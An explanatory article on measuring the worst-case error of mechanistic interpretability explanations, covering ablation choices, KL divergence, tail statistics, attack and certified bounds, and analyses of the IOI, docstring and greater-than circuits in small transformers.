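# Worst-case error metrics for evaluating mechanistic interpretability explanations

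## How is the error of a mechanistic explanation measured?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's parameters, internal activations and behaviour to learn how it computes its outputs. They usually propose an explanation, which is a simpler object meant to do what the network does on some set of inputs. Nobody can check an explanation by reading through millions of parameters, so researchers run the network and the explanation on the same inputs and measure how much the outputs differ.

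Most published scores average that distance over many inputs. Worst-case error metrics describe its upper end, such as the error that only one case in a hundred exceeds, the largest error found by a deliberate search, or a proven upper bound. Any such number depends on the choice of explanation type, the stand-in for whatever the explanation leaves out, the distance measure, and the set of cases. Two papers that both report a "worst case" may differ considerably in these choices.

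### Transformers and the forms of explanation

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, which it updates layer by layer. These vectors are called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

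*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream after any layer as the input embedding plus the sum of everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far, leaving aside some rescaling steps. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can subtract one component's contribution, add a different one in its place, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

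A circuit is a subset of a network's components or connections that researchers claim is enough to carry out a task. One much-studied task is completing a passage such as "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the station. Tom gave a ring to" with the name Anna.

A replacement network, by contrast, is a new network that researchers train to stand in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder encodes a vector of activations as a few active "features" from a large dictionary and rebuilds the vector from them. A transcoder has the same architecture but a different training objective. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, describes the autoencoder as reconstructing an MLP's output from that same output, and the transcoder as predicting it from the MLP's input. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP entirely, while this kind of autoencoder can run only after the MLP has.

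Some explanations are high-level causal models, which consist of a few variables, rules that link them, and a map from the network's activations to the variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the standard test. The experimenter copies the values of some variables from the model's run on a second, "donor" input into its run on the first input, makes the corresponding swap inside the real network, and compares the two outcomes. A hand-written algorithm can be even simpler. One candidate for text with repeated sequences is "find the last place where the current token occurred and predict whatever came after it", which yields C after A B C A B. Such an algorithm outputs a single token, while the network outputs a probability for every token, so the researcher has to compare the predicted tokens unless they supply the algorithm with probabilities.

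### What fills the gap

A circuit cannot run by itself because its heads take their input from a residual stream to which every other component also contributes. Replacing those other contributions is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

Zero ablation sets the contributions to zero. This is easy but somewhat arbitrary, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeat the criticism that such values may never have occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average over some dataset, which keeps whatever is constant across inputs and removes whatever varies. An average of many activations need not resemble any one of them, so mean ablation can also put the network in a state unlike those it was trained on. Resample ablation uses the component's actual output on some other input, called the patch input.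 The input being explained is called the clean input.

For circuits made of connections, resample ablation goes as follows in the procedure of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*:

1. Run the intact model on the patch input and store what each component contributes.
2. Start a run on the clean input.
3. Wherever component X feeds component Y through a connection outside the circuit, subtract X's clean contribution from Y's input and add X's stored contribution from the patch run.
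4. Carry the run through to the end and record the probabilities for the next token.

One head can therefore pass clean information to some later components and patched information to others in the same run. The output at step 4 depends on both the clean sentence and the patch sentence. If the clean input stays "Anna and Tom went to the station" but the patch sentence changes, the same circuit can make a different prediction. So the circuit's output on a sentence is defined only for a given patch sentence.

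The per-input error needs two arguments for this reason. Write M(x) for the model's output on input x, and E(x, a) for the explanation's output on x when the ablated parts take the values a. Then

e(x, a) = the distance between M(x) and E(x, a).

Under zero or mean ablation, a is a constant. Under resample ablation, it depends on the patch input. In the test of a causal model, a consists of the donor input and the choice of which variables to swap. When a transcoder replaces an MLP, there is nothing to fill in, so the error depends only on x.

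### Which distance

For language models the most common distance between two outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the explanation gives it qᵢ, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, never negative, and has no upper limit.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a model that gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For an explanation that gives them 0.5 and 0.5,

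0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

For an explanation that gives them 0.001 and 0.999,

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999) = 6.122 − 0.230 ≈ 5.9 nats.

An explanation that amounts to a coin flip has a small error. Confidently picking the wrong token makes the error sixteen times as large, and the error keeps growing as the probability of the model's preferred token shrinks.

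When the model is nearly certain of one answer, the KL divergence is roughly −ln q, where q is the probability that the explanation gives to that answer. This is because the divergence is the sum of −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is then close to −ln q, and Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is then close to zero. The approximation helps with interpreting large errors. An error of 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 5%, 7 nats to about 0.09%, and 12 nats to about six in a million. The approximation is less accurate when the model is less sure. In the example above, it would give 6.9 nats instead of 5.9.

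The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them in the coin-flip example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso put the model's distribution first, so the error is large wherever the explanation assigns almost no probability to an output that is likely under the model.

Another way to measure the error is to compare logits. The logit difference on the sentence about Anna and Tom is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom", which equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names. In the two-token example, the model's logit difference is ln 9, or 2.2. The coin flip has a logit difference of 0 and the confidently wrong explanation has −6.9, so their errors are 2.2 and 9.1. Hadad and colleagues instead use "logit difference" to mean the gap between the model's logit and the circuit's logit for the correct class. That gap can be zero even when the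 prediction flips, since a circuit may match the model's logit for the correct class and still give another class a higher logit.

Researchers often rescale a logit difference into a recovery score. With g for the logit difference, the score is

(g on the patched run − g on the corrupted run) / (g on the clean run − g on the corrupted run),

where the corrupted run is the run on the patch input and the patched run restores some components to their clean values. Full recovery is 1 and no recovery is 0. Asiaee clips the score to the range from 0 to 1, because his statistical guarantees need a bounded quantity. For averages this does little harm. For worst cases it is a real loss, because a run that ends up far below the corrupted baseline gets the same 0 as one that merely fails to improve on it. Leaving the score unclipped has its own trouble. As Barez and colleagues point out, the denominator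 can be close to zero, and a hunt for the most extreme score may then just turn up inputs on which the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

For vectors that don't represent probabilities, such as the output of an MLP and its reconstruction, the usual average measure is normalised mean squared error. The worst-case counterpart is the largest-coordinate norm, which is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries of the two vectors. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to transcoders and sparse autoencoders by looking for the smallest δ such that every coordinate of the difference lies between −δ and δ. This local difference doesn't directly measure the error in the model's predictions, because later layers may shrink or amplify it.

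The other option is to put the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much its output degrades. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports the rise in cross-entropy loss from replacing all four MLP layers of a small model at once with sparse reconstructions. This loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. It therefore compares the altered model with the text, and only indirectly with the original model. On some tokens the altered model will happen to do better, and those gains offset worse predictions elsewhere.

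### From many errors to one number

Each pair of x and a gives one error, and an evaluation produces thousands or millions of them, usually summarized by their mean. In the evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues, sufficiency is the model's average performance with everything outside the chosen components ablated, divided by the intact model's average performance. Most of their other intervention scores are also averages over inputs.

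An invented example shows how the summaries that concentrate on large errors differ. Suppose 95 of 100 cases have an error of 0.1 nats, four have an error of 2, and one has an error of 12. The last column of the table gives the results if the worst error is 40 instead.

| Summary | Definition | Worst error 12 | Worst error 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average over all cases | 0.295 | 0.575 |
| 95th percentile | error that 95% of cases do not exceed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
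| 99th percentile | error that 99% of cases do not exceed | 2 | 2 |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | average over the worst 5% of cases | 4 | 9.6 |
| Failure rate above 1 nat | share of cases with an error over 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Maximum | largest error | 12 | 40 |

The tail mean is also called expected shortfall or CVaR, terms from finance. A tail percentile doesn't measure how large the errors beyond it are: the 95th percentile here is only 0.1, although the cases beyond it average 4 nats. The failure rate has the same limitation, and it depends on a threshold that the evaluator has to fix before looking at the results. The tail mean and the maximum do reflect the size of the worst error, but they depend on very few cases.

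### Worst over what?

The error depends on both the clean input and the ablation values, so "the worst case" is ambiguous until somebody states what varies. Suppose there are two inputs and two choices of ablation values, with errors of 0 and 4 on the first input and 1 and 1 on the second. The overall mean is 1.5, but the worst case can mean any of three numbers. The overall maximum is 4. Averaging over the ablation values and then taking the worse input gives 2. Taking the worse choice of ablation values for each input and then averaging over inputs gives 2.5.

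Hadad and colleagues define robustness separately for the two arguments. A circuit is input-robust if, with the ablation values fixed, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most ε. It is patching-robust if, for each input on a fixed list, its output stays within δ of the network's for every set of ablation values that the network produces on some input in the region. A circuit can have either property without the other, and one can also require both.

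Pessimal ablation is a harsher variant that sets the unexplained parts of the model to whatever values hurt its performance most, even if no input produces those values. Allowing more values can't lower the maximum error, but it makes that error harder to interpret, since the damage may come from an internal state that the network never enters.

The same is true of the choice of inputs. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each clean sentence only with patch sentences that mentioned the same place and object, the mean error of one published circuit was 0.59 nats. It rose to 5.15 nats when any patch sentence could be paired with any clean one. They defend the unrestricted pairing because the published account of the circuit gives places and objects no role, so scrambling them should not hurt the circuit's performance. A defender of the circuit could reply that its discoverers tested only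 matched pairs. No error metric can settle this dispute, because it is about what the explanation was supposed to cover. Asiaee makes a similar argument about causal models, that a score applies only to the mixture of inputs and interventions that produced it. For example, swapping each variable with probability 0.5 tests a much stronger claim than swapping each with probability 0.1.

Hadad and colleagues note that, for continuous regions, too small an ε makes the test trivial, while too large an ε admits unrealistic inputs. The problem is worse for text because tokens are discrete. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses small boxes around the vectors that represent tokens, and most points in these boxes don't correspond to any possible text.

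### Samples, attacks and proofs

Even after the set of cases is chosen, the largest error over it is usually unknown. Three kinds of published figures bound the true maximum from different sides.

Sampling requires the least computation. The evaluator draws many pairs of x and a at random, computes the error for each, and reports the largest error or a high percentile. The largest sampled error is a lower bound on the true maximum, and it tends to increase with sample size, so two sampled maxima are hard to compare unless the sample sizes match. A percentile stabilizes as the sample grows, but it describes only the distribution the evaluator sampled from.

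An attack searches for inputs with large errors instead of drawing inputs at random. Projected gradient descent, the standard method for continuous inputs, starts from a point in the allowed region and repeatedly shifts it a little in the direction that increases the error, moving it back inside if it has left the region. The search is usually run from many starting points, and the largest error it finds is called an attack bound. Like the largest error found by random sampling, this is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a better search might find a larger one, but it is often much higher than random sampling gives for the same effort. For the same reason, failing to find a large error does not prove that none exists. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the results of combined sampling and attack as this kind of one-sided evidence. If the search finds violations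 in 30 of 100 regions, a sound proof method can certify at most the other 70.

A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, can prove that the error never exceeds some value in that region. This value, called a certified bound, may be well above the true maximum, because verifiers usually save time by using approximations that can overestimate the maximum but never underestimate it. A verifier can also run out of time without returning a result.

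Asiaee uses the word "certified" in a different sense. His method certifies, with a stated confidence, that the average score over the declared inputs and interventions lies within a computed interval. This statistical guarantee still allows very large errors on rare inputs.

The true worst-case error over a region lies between the attack bound and the certified bound for that region. If an attack finds an error of 3 and a verifier proves that the error never exceeds 8, the explanation passes at a tolerance of 10 and fails at a tolerance of 2. A tolerance of 5 remains undecided until a stronger attack finds an error above 5 or a tighter proof shows that the error never exceeds 5.

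## Why can a good average hide failures?

An average can hide large errors in several ways, most simply when the errors are rare. Suppose an explanation has an error of 0.5 nats on 99% of inputs and 8 nats on the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.575 nats, barely above 0.5. Yet an error of 8 nats means that the explanation assigns a probability of about 0.03% to an answer the model is nearly certain of. An explanation with an error of 0.575 nats on every input would have the same mean but never be badly wrong.

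Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found something similar in a well-known circuit for the Anna and Tom task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 small itself preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 generated prompts.

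Zhang and colleagues measured how often the circuit picked the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. Its recovery score, computed from average logit differences, was still high at 0.956, and agreement over all prompts would also be high, at about 98.8%. But a circuit that always named the correct person would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes. Overall agreement is therefore very weak evidence that this circuit explains GPT-2 rather than just solving the task.

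Part of the gap arises because a model's wrong answers are often close calls, which a small difference between model and circuit can flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the wrong answers with right answers that had equally narrow margins. On some multiple-choice science questions, this removed the gap. For example, one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the narrow ones, compared with 54.9% of wrong answers. On IOI, some gap remained in every configuration they report.

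The published IOI circuit also lacked computation that decides the answer on some of the prompts where the model errs. Such prompts are too rare to move the average much. When the researchers added 63 combinations of attention head and token position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on fresh prompts, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model's right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, it reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Part of the missing computation depends on which object the sentence mentions.

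The average can look good because the cases where a circuit fails are rare, but rarity doesn't always cause the failures. In one experiment with Gemma-2, wrong answers made up 38% of the examples the discovery algorithm used to build its circuits. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

### What a mean does guarantee

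A mean does put some limit on large errors, as long as no error can be negative. Suppose a share s of the cases has an error of t or more. Those cases alone add at least s × t to the mean, and the other cases can't subtract anything, so the mean is at least s × t. Dividing by t gives Markov's inequality:

share of cases with an error of t or more ≤ mean / t.

If the mean KL divergence is 0.6, at most 10% of cases can have an error of 6 or more. An error of 6 means the explanation gives a probability of about 0.25% to an answer the model is nearly certain of, so a mean of 0.6 is compatible with a serious failure on one case in ten. The mean alone can't give a tighter bound, because if 90% of errors are 0 and 10% are 6, the mean is exactly 0.6.

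The same inequality limits the tail percentiles. The 99th percentile can be at most 100 times the mean, which is 60 nats in this example and far too high to be useful. The average error within a group that makes up 1% of the inputs has the same limit. The maximum has no limit unless the number of cases is finite, because an error can be arbitrarily large if it is rare enough. These limits also assume that the evaluator knows the true mean. The mean of a random sample may be too low because the sample happened to contain none of the rare bad cases.

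The mean is more informative when the error on each case is either 0 or 1, as it is when the evaluator only records whether two answers match, because it then equals the failure rate. But it still doesn't show which cases fail. Based on a calculation from Zhang and colleagues' figures, about 60% of the IOI circuit's mismatches fall on the 0.9% of prompts that the model gets wrong.

### Overshoots that offset undershoots

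Markov's inequality fails for signed scores because its proof assumes that cases below the threshold contribute at least zero to the average. Negative scores can offset any number of large positive ones.

Suppose the model's logit difference between the right and the wrong name is 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit's average is also 3, so it recovers 100% of the average logit difference. But its logit difference is double the model's on the first prompt, and on the second it gives both names the same logit. The signed errors of +3 and −3 cancel in the average, as would errors of +300 and −300. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents this cancellation, and KL divergence avoids it because it is never negative.

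Wang and colleagues averaged their IOI circuit's logit difference over the prompts, divided it by the model's average, and got 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed the percentage for each prompt separately. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and several outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many single prompts. They also worried that researchers who choose a circuit by its average may partly be selecting for extremes that happen to cancel out, and they urged the field to report the worst case as well as the average.

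The outliers make the circuit's errors look larger than they are, though. Suppose the model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4, 4 and 1.1. The circuit is off by one logit on one prompt. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a recovery of 112%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 100%, 100% and 1,100%, which average 433%. The third score is huge only because the model's logits for the two names are almost equal on that prompt. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave a much higher score than dividing the averages.

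In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that small denominators cause most of the extreme scores. The scores still varied wildly when the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit several prompts at once. For one prompt, the recovery score was 0.267 away from its ideal value of 1 with a 31-connection circuit and about 80 away with a larger one. The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between model and circuit without dividing by the model's effect, the gap instead tended to be larger where that effect was larger.

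This makes the outliers at tens of thousands of percent much weaker evidence of failure. It less clearly explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues also did not rerun Miller and colleagues' test, since they used probability differences and circuits they had discovered themselves. Their result still matters for reporting a worst case. A search for the worst recovery score will mostly find prompts with the near-zero denominators that Barez and colleagues warn of, while a search for the largest plain gap will tend to find quite different prompts.

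### A score that depends on the ablation

An average can also be good only because of how the evaluator replaced the activations outside the circuit. For example, a component outside the circuit might add 5 to the logit of every name, whatever the input. Mean and resample ablation both keep this constant contribution, so the circuit still chooses between Anna and Tom, and its error can be close to zero. Zero ablation removes the contribution. The same circuit may then predict "the" instead of a name, and its error may be several nats on every prompt.

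Miller and colleagues give a case in which the right answer is known, a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection gives an attention head only the position of each character, which is the same information for every string. Resample ablation replaces the connection's values with identical ones from another string, so the circuit can do without the connection. Under zero ablation, the circuit needs it. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to recover the true circuit imperfectly, but that circuit had been defined using zero ablation, while the algorithms used resampling or approximations of it. Two of the algorithms also ablated whole components instead of connections. When Miller and colleagues changed those two to ablate connections and used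 resample ablation to define the true circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

With the IOI circuit, they varied the details of the ablation one at a time:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole attention heads, raised the score considerably. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
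- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing those that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more prompts to obtain the values for mean ablation raised it.

All of these choices are reasonable. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination. They concluded that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' method, and that which circuit is best for a set of prompts depends on how one ablates the rest of the model.

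Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that helps the model Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy dropped to 0%, worse than guessing, because the patch prompt always mentioned an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The researchers add that this doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

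Changing the ablation method can move the average and the rare failures in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues switched the IOI circuit from mean to resample ablation, its recovery score fell from 0.956 to 0.644 and its agreement with the model's right answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. But the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 15.2% to 40.6%.

### Higher scores for worse circuits

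If all circuits gained or lost equally from a change of ablation, the scores would still rank them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They started from a reference circuit for each of fourteen tasks. For four of the tasks, including IOI, earlier researchers had worked out circuits in trained language models. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built around known circuits.

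The test went as follows:

1. Remove some number of components from the reference circuit and add the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from a single component to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions of each size.
2. Score every resulting circuit by its mean KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
3. On 100 other prompts, measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, always under resample ablation.
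4. Compare the circuits in pairs, and count a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score in step 2 has the lower agreement in step 3.

The circuits in each pair are the same size, so neither has an advantage from keeping more of the model. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the score misranks on three tasks. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points of agreement one loses, on average, by trusting the score in a misranked pair. On Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than another, the researchers measured correct completions instead of agreement.

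| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench task 97 | 4.5% (11.6) | 9.9% (23.0) | 18.2% (23.2) |
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |

On task 97, edited circuits that agreed less with the model than the reference circuit never scored better than it. A researcher who checked only whether the score ranks the reference circuit correctly would have found no problem, although the score misranked up to 18.2% of the alternatives.

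Part of the misranking in the mean and zero ablation columns may just be the disagreement between ablation methods that Miller and colleagues had already described, because Step 3 uses resample ablation throughout. The resampling column is the fairer test, and many of its reversals are small. Across the four language-model tasks, the median loss was one percentage point, which on IOI amounts to three answers out of 300. But 333 of the 2,879 reversals lost at least five points, and on task 97 the average loss was more than eleven. The score was no more reliable at ranking circuits from four automated discovery methods. On the language-model tasks, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs under resampling, depending on the method.

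Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call context distortion, in which the components inside a circuit may behave differently when their input from outside the circuit comes from another prompt or from an average. To test this, they picked 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration corrected the ranking, on new prompts as well. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem. But restoring signals isn't a better way to score circuits, since the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

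This evidence shows a flaw in a score, but not that tail metrics would fix it. The scores in the study are averages, and so is the measure of agreement. A tail percentile can make the same mistake as the mean. Suppose circuit A has an error of 0.1 on 98 cases and 12 on the other two, while circuit B has an error of 0.1 on 90 cases and 1 on the other ten. Each circuit gives the wrong answer only on its high-error cases. A agrees with the model more often, 98% against 90%, but its mean error is 0.338 against B's 0.19, and its 99th percentile is 12 against 1. Whether A is the better explanation depends on whether frequent small failures matter more than rare large ones. If the ablation produces the misleading errors, taking the largest of them won't help.

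### Explanations that agree on the test set

Failures can also lie outside the test data. The logical function XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The formulas x + y − 2xy and |x − y| both compute it perfectly on all four possible inputs, but at x = y = 0.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. If the test consists of the four standard inputs, the mean and maximum differences between the formulas are both 0, so even a worst-case metric would miss the difference unless the test included other inputs.

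Real networks behave similarly. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, the second post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", describes an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, small enough that the experimenters could list every possible subcircuit. Several subcircuits matched the network on all four inputs, including some that used different neurons, so neither accuracy nor simply choosing the smallest subcircuit settled which one was right.

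The experimenters then tested the subcircuits on noisy inputs and on stretched ones, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). For a network that had seen noisy inputs during training, the two leading subcircuits remained hard to tell apart. For a network trained with almost no noise, the subcircuits behaved very differently on inputs other than the four standard ones, but neither was better on both tests. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 on noisy inputs and worse on stretched ones. The experimenters suspect that such tests are informative only to the extent that the network itself has learned the intended rule beyond its training data, though they call the evidence suggestive. In later posts, they examine the network's internals instead. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, reports that intervening on single neurons helped to tell the subcircuits apart.

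In language models, prompt wording can have the same role as the four standard inputs. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, using prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits for prompts in the same group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one prompt to push the model toward plural verbs on another, but the model shifted toward singular verbs. An average over a few templates therefore describes only those templates, and Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a single circuit that covers every way of phrasing a task.

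One can at least test a circuit on versions of the task that were not used to derive it, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does. Some drop in the score is expected by chance. To measure this variation, the researchers repeatedly resampled the same 200 test prompts, keeping the circuit and task fixed, and compared average faithfulness between pairs of samples. For a typical version of the task, one pair in twenty differed by more than about 5.6 percentage points, so a smaller drop on a new version is weak evidence that the circuit fails there.

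## What did the worst inputs show about three published circuits?

In July 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took three circuits published by other researchers and looked for the inputs on which each circuit differed most from its model. Two of the circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the third comes from another small model, a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. The study reports percentiles and maxima, and also lists the ten worst cases for each circuit so readers can see what kind of mistake produces a large error.

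### Three tasks and a million pairs

The IOI circuit completes prompts such as "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", where the right answer is Erica. The greater-than circuit completes prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any ending from 95 to 99 is right.

The docstring circuit works on Python code. A docstring is a description at the top of a function, often with one line for each parameter. Suppose a function takes the parameters image, width, height and mode. If its docstring has described width and height and just begun another parameter line, the model should write "mode".

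The patch inputs keep the form of the task but remove the clue to the answer. For IOI, they mention three different people, as in "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". For greater-than, the year always ends in 01, so almost any later ending is valid. For docstring, the parameters in the description may differ from those in the function's definition, so the definition's order no longer shows which parameter comes next.

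For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 patch inputs and paired every clean input with every patch input. For each of the million pairs, they computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's output under resample ablation. They reported the mean, several high percentiles and the maximum.

Although the paper's title includes the word "adversarial", nobody optimized the inputs to make the error large. The maximum is the largest error in a random sample, so it doesn't bound the error an attack could produce. The million pairs are also weaker evidence than a million independent samples would be, because each patch input appears in 1,000 of them. The paper treats the pairs more like 1,000 independent samples when it applies its formula for how many samples a percentile needs.

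### How the pairing changes the errors

Besides these freely mixed pairs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew a million pairs per task using the narrower pairing of the original datasets. In these matched pairs, the IOI patch keeps the clean input's place and object, the greater-than patch keeps its event and century, and the docstring patch changes only parameter names. All errors in the table are in nats.

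| Circuit | Patch inputs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

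Matching the patches lowers every error in the table, but it lowers the mean much more than the maximum. For IOI, the mean falls almost ninefold and the maximum less than twofold, so the maximum rises from about three times the mean with mixed patches to about fifteen times with matched ones.

With mixed patches, the IOI circuit's median error of 5.12 nats is enough to show that something is wrong. An error that size corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for an answer the model is nearly certain of. With matched patches, three quarters of the pairs have an error of 0.80 nats or less, and the mean looks respectable. The serious failures appear only far out in the tail, where one pair in a thousand has an error of 3.85 nats or more. The matched results are therefore the stronger reason to look beyond the average, even though the mixed results contain the larger errors.

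The pairing also changes which circuit looks worst. IOI has the highest mean, 99th percentile and maximum with mixed patches, but docstring is highest on all three measures with matched patches.

The last column shows how unusual each worst error is, but only the error itself shows how badly the circuit did. The worst matched error for greater-than is mild, at 0.60 nats. It is still 8.5 standard deviations above the mean, further out than either of the maxima above 12 nats, because the standard deviation is only 0.06 nats.

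### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

The IOI prompts mention one of eight objects with equal probability, so a kiss or a necklace should appear in about a quarter of them. Among the ten worst mixed pairs, six of the clean prompts mention one or the other. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the whole mixed sample by object, prompts with a kiss or a necklace had especially large errors in the highest percentiles, though some other objects also did badly. They guess that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when the sentence is romantic.

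The ten pairs alone are weak evidence for this. The other four clean prompts, including the one in the worst pair, mention a basketball, and all four kisses come from the same sentence about Erica and Justin. In all ten clean prompts, a man gives something to a woman, while the names in the patch sentences are usually men's. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern, and the list can't show whether the romance or the names made the difference.

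Kisses and necklaces appear in seven of the ten prompts on the matched list, and the recipients include both men and women. The association with these objects is therefore better supported than the association with the recipient's gender.

The circuit also makes a different mistake in each list. In eight of the ten mixed pairs, its most likely next word is "them". That word would fit the patch sentence, where Daniel can give a drink to Samuel and Adam, so the components outside the circuit seem to carry the patch sentence's continuation into the output. In all ten matched pairs, the circuit predicts the giver's name. In one of them, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital, and the prompt ends with "Steven gave a kiss to". The model's top answer is Alicia, but the circuit gives Steven more than 200 times the probability of any other word.

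The matched failure counts more against the published explanation, because the circuit is supposed to explain how the model picks the recipient over the giver. On this prompt the circuit picks the giver with high confidence, even though the patch sentence has the same place and object. The patch may still contribute to some of these errors, since in three of the ten matched pairs the patch sentence also happens to contain the giver's name.

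### A parameter from the wrong function

The docstring circuit's worst mixed errors have a more obvious common factor. Seven of the ten involve the same patch input, a function called "image" whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In one of these pairs, the clean function has the parameters "token", "field", "request", "content", "order" and "new". The docstring so far describes "request" and "content", and the model correctly continues with "order". The circuit predicts "file", which doesn't occur in the clean prompt.

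The word can only have come from the patch, so some route outside the circuit must be able to influence which parameter the model predicts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the components on this route may be active only on certain inputs. Alternatively, this patch may be unusually strong because it contains three versions of the same word. The researchers didn't test either idea, and when they grouped the docstring prompts by content, they found no pattern they could confirm statistically.

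With matched patches, the circuit usually fails in a different way, by predicting a parameter that has already occurred in the clean prompt but is not the one that comes next.

### Why late years give larger errors

The greater-than circuit has its largest mixed errors on years that end in a high number, such as 1694. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that one could have predicted this. After 1694, only five endings are valid. After a patch year such as 1601, 98 are. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the five, while the patch values push the circuit all the way to an even spread over the 98. The KL divergence is then

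ln(98/5) ≈ 2.98 nats.

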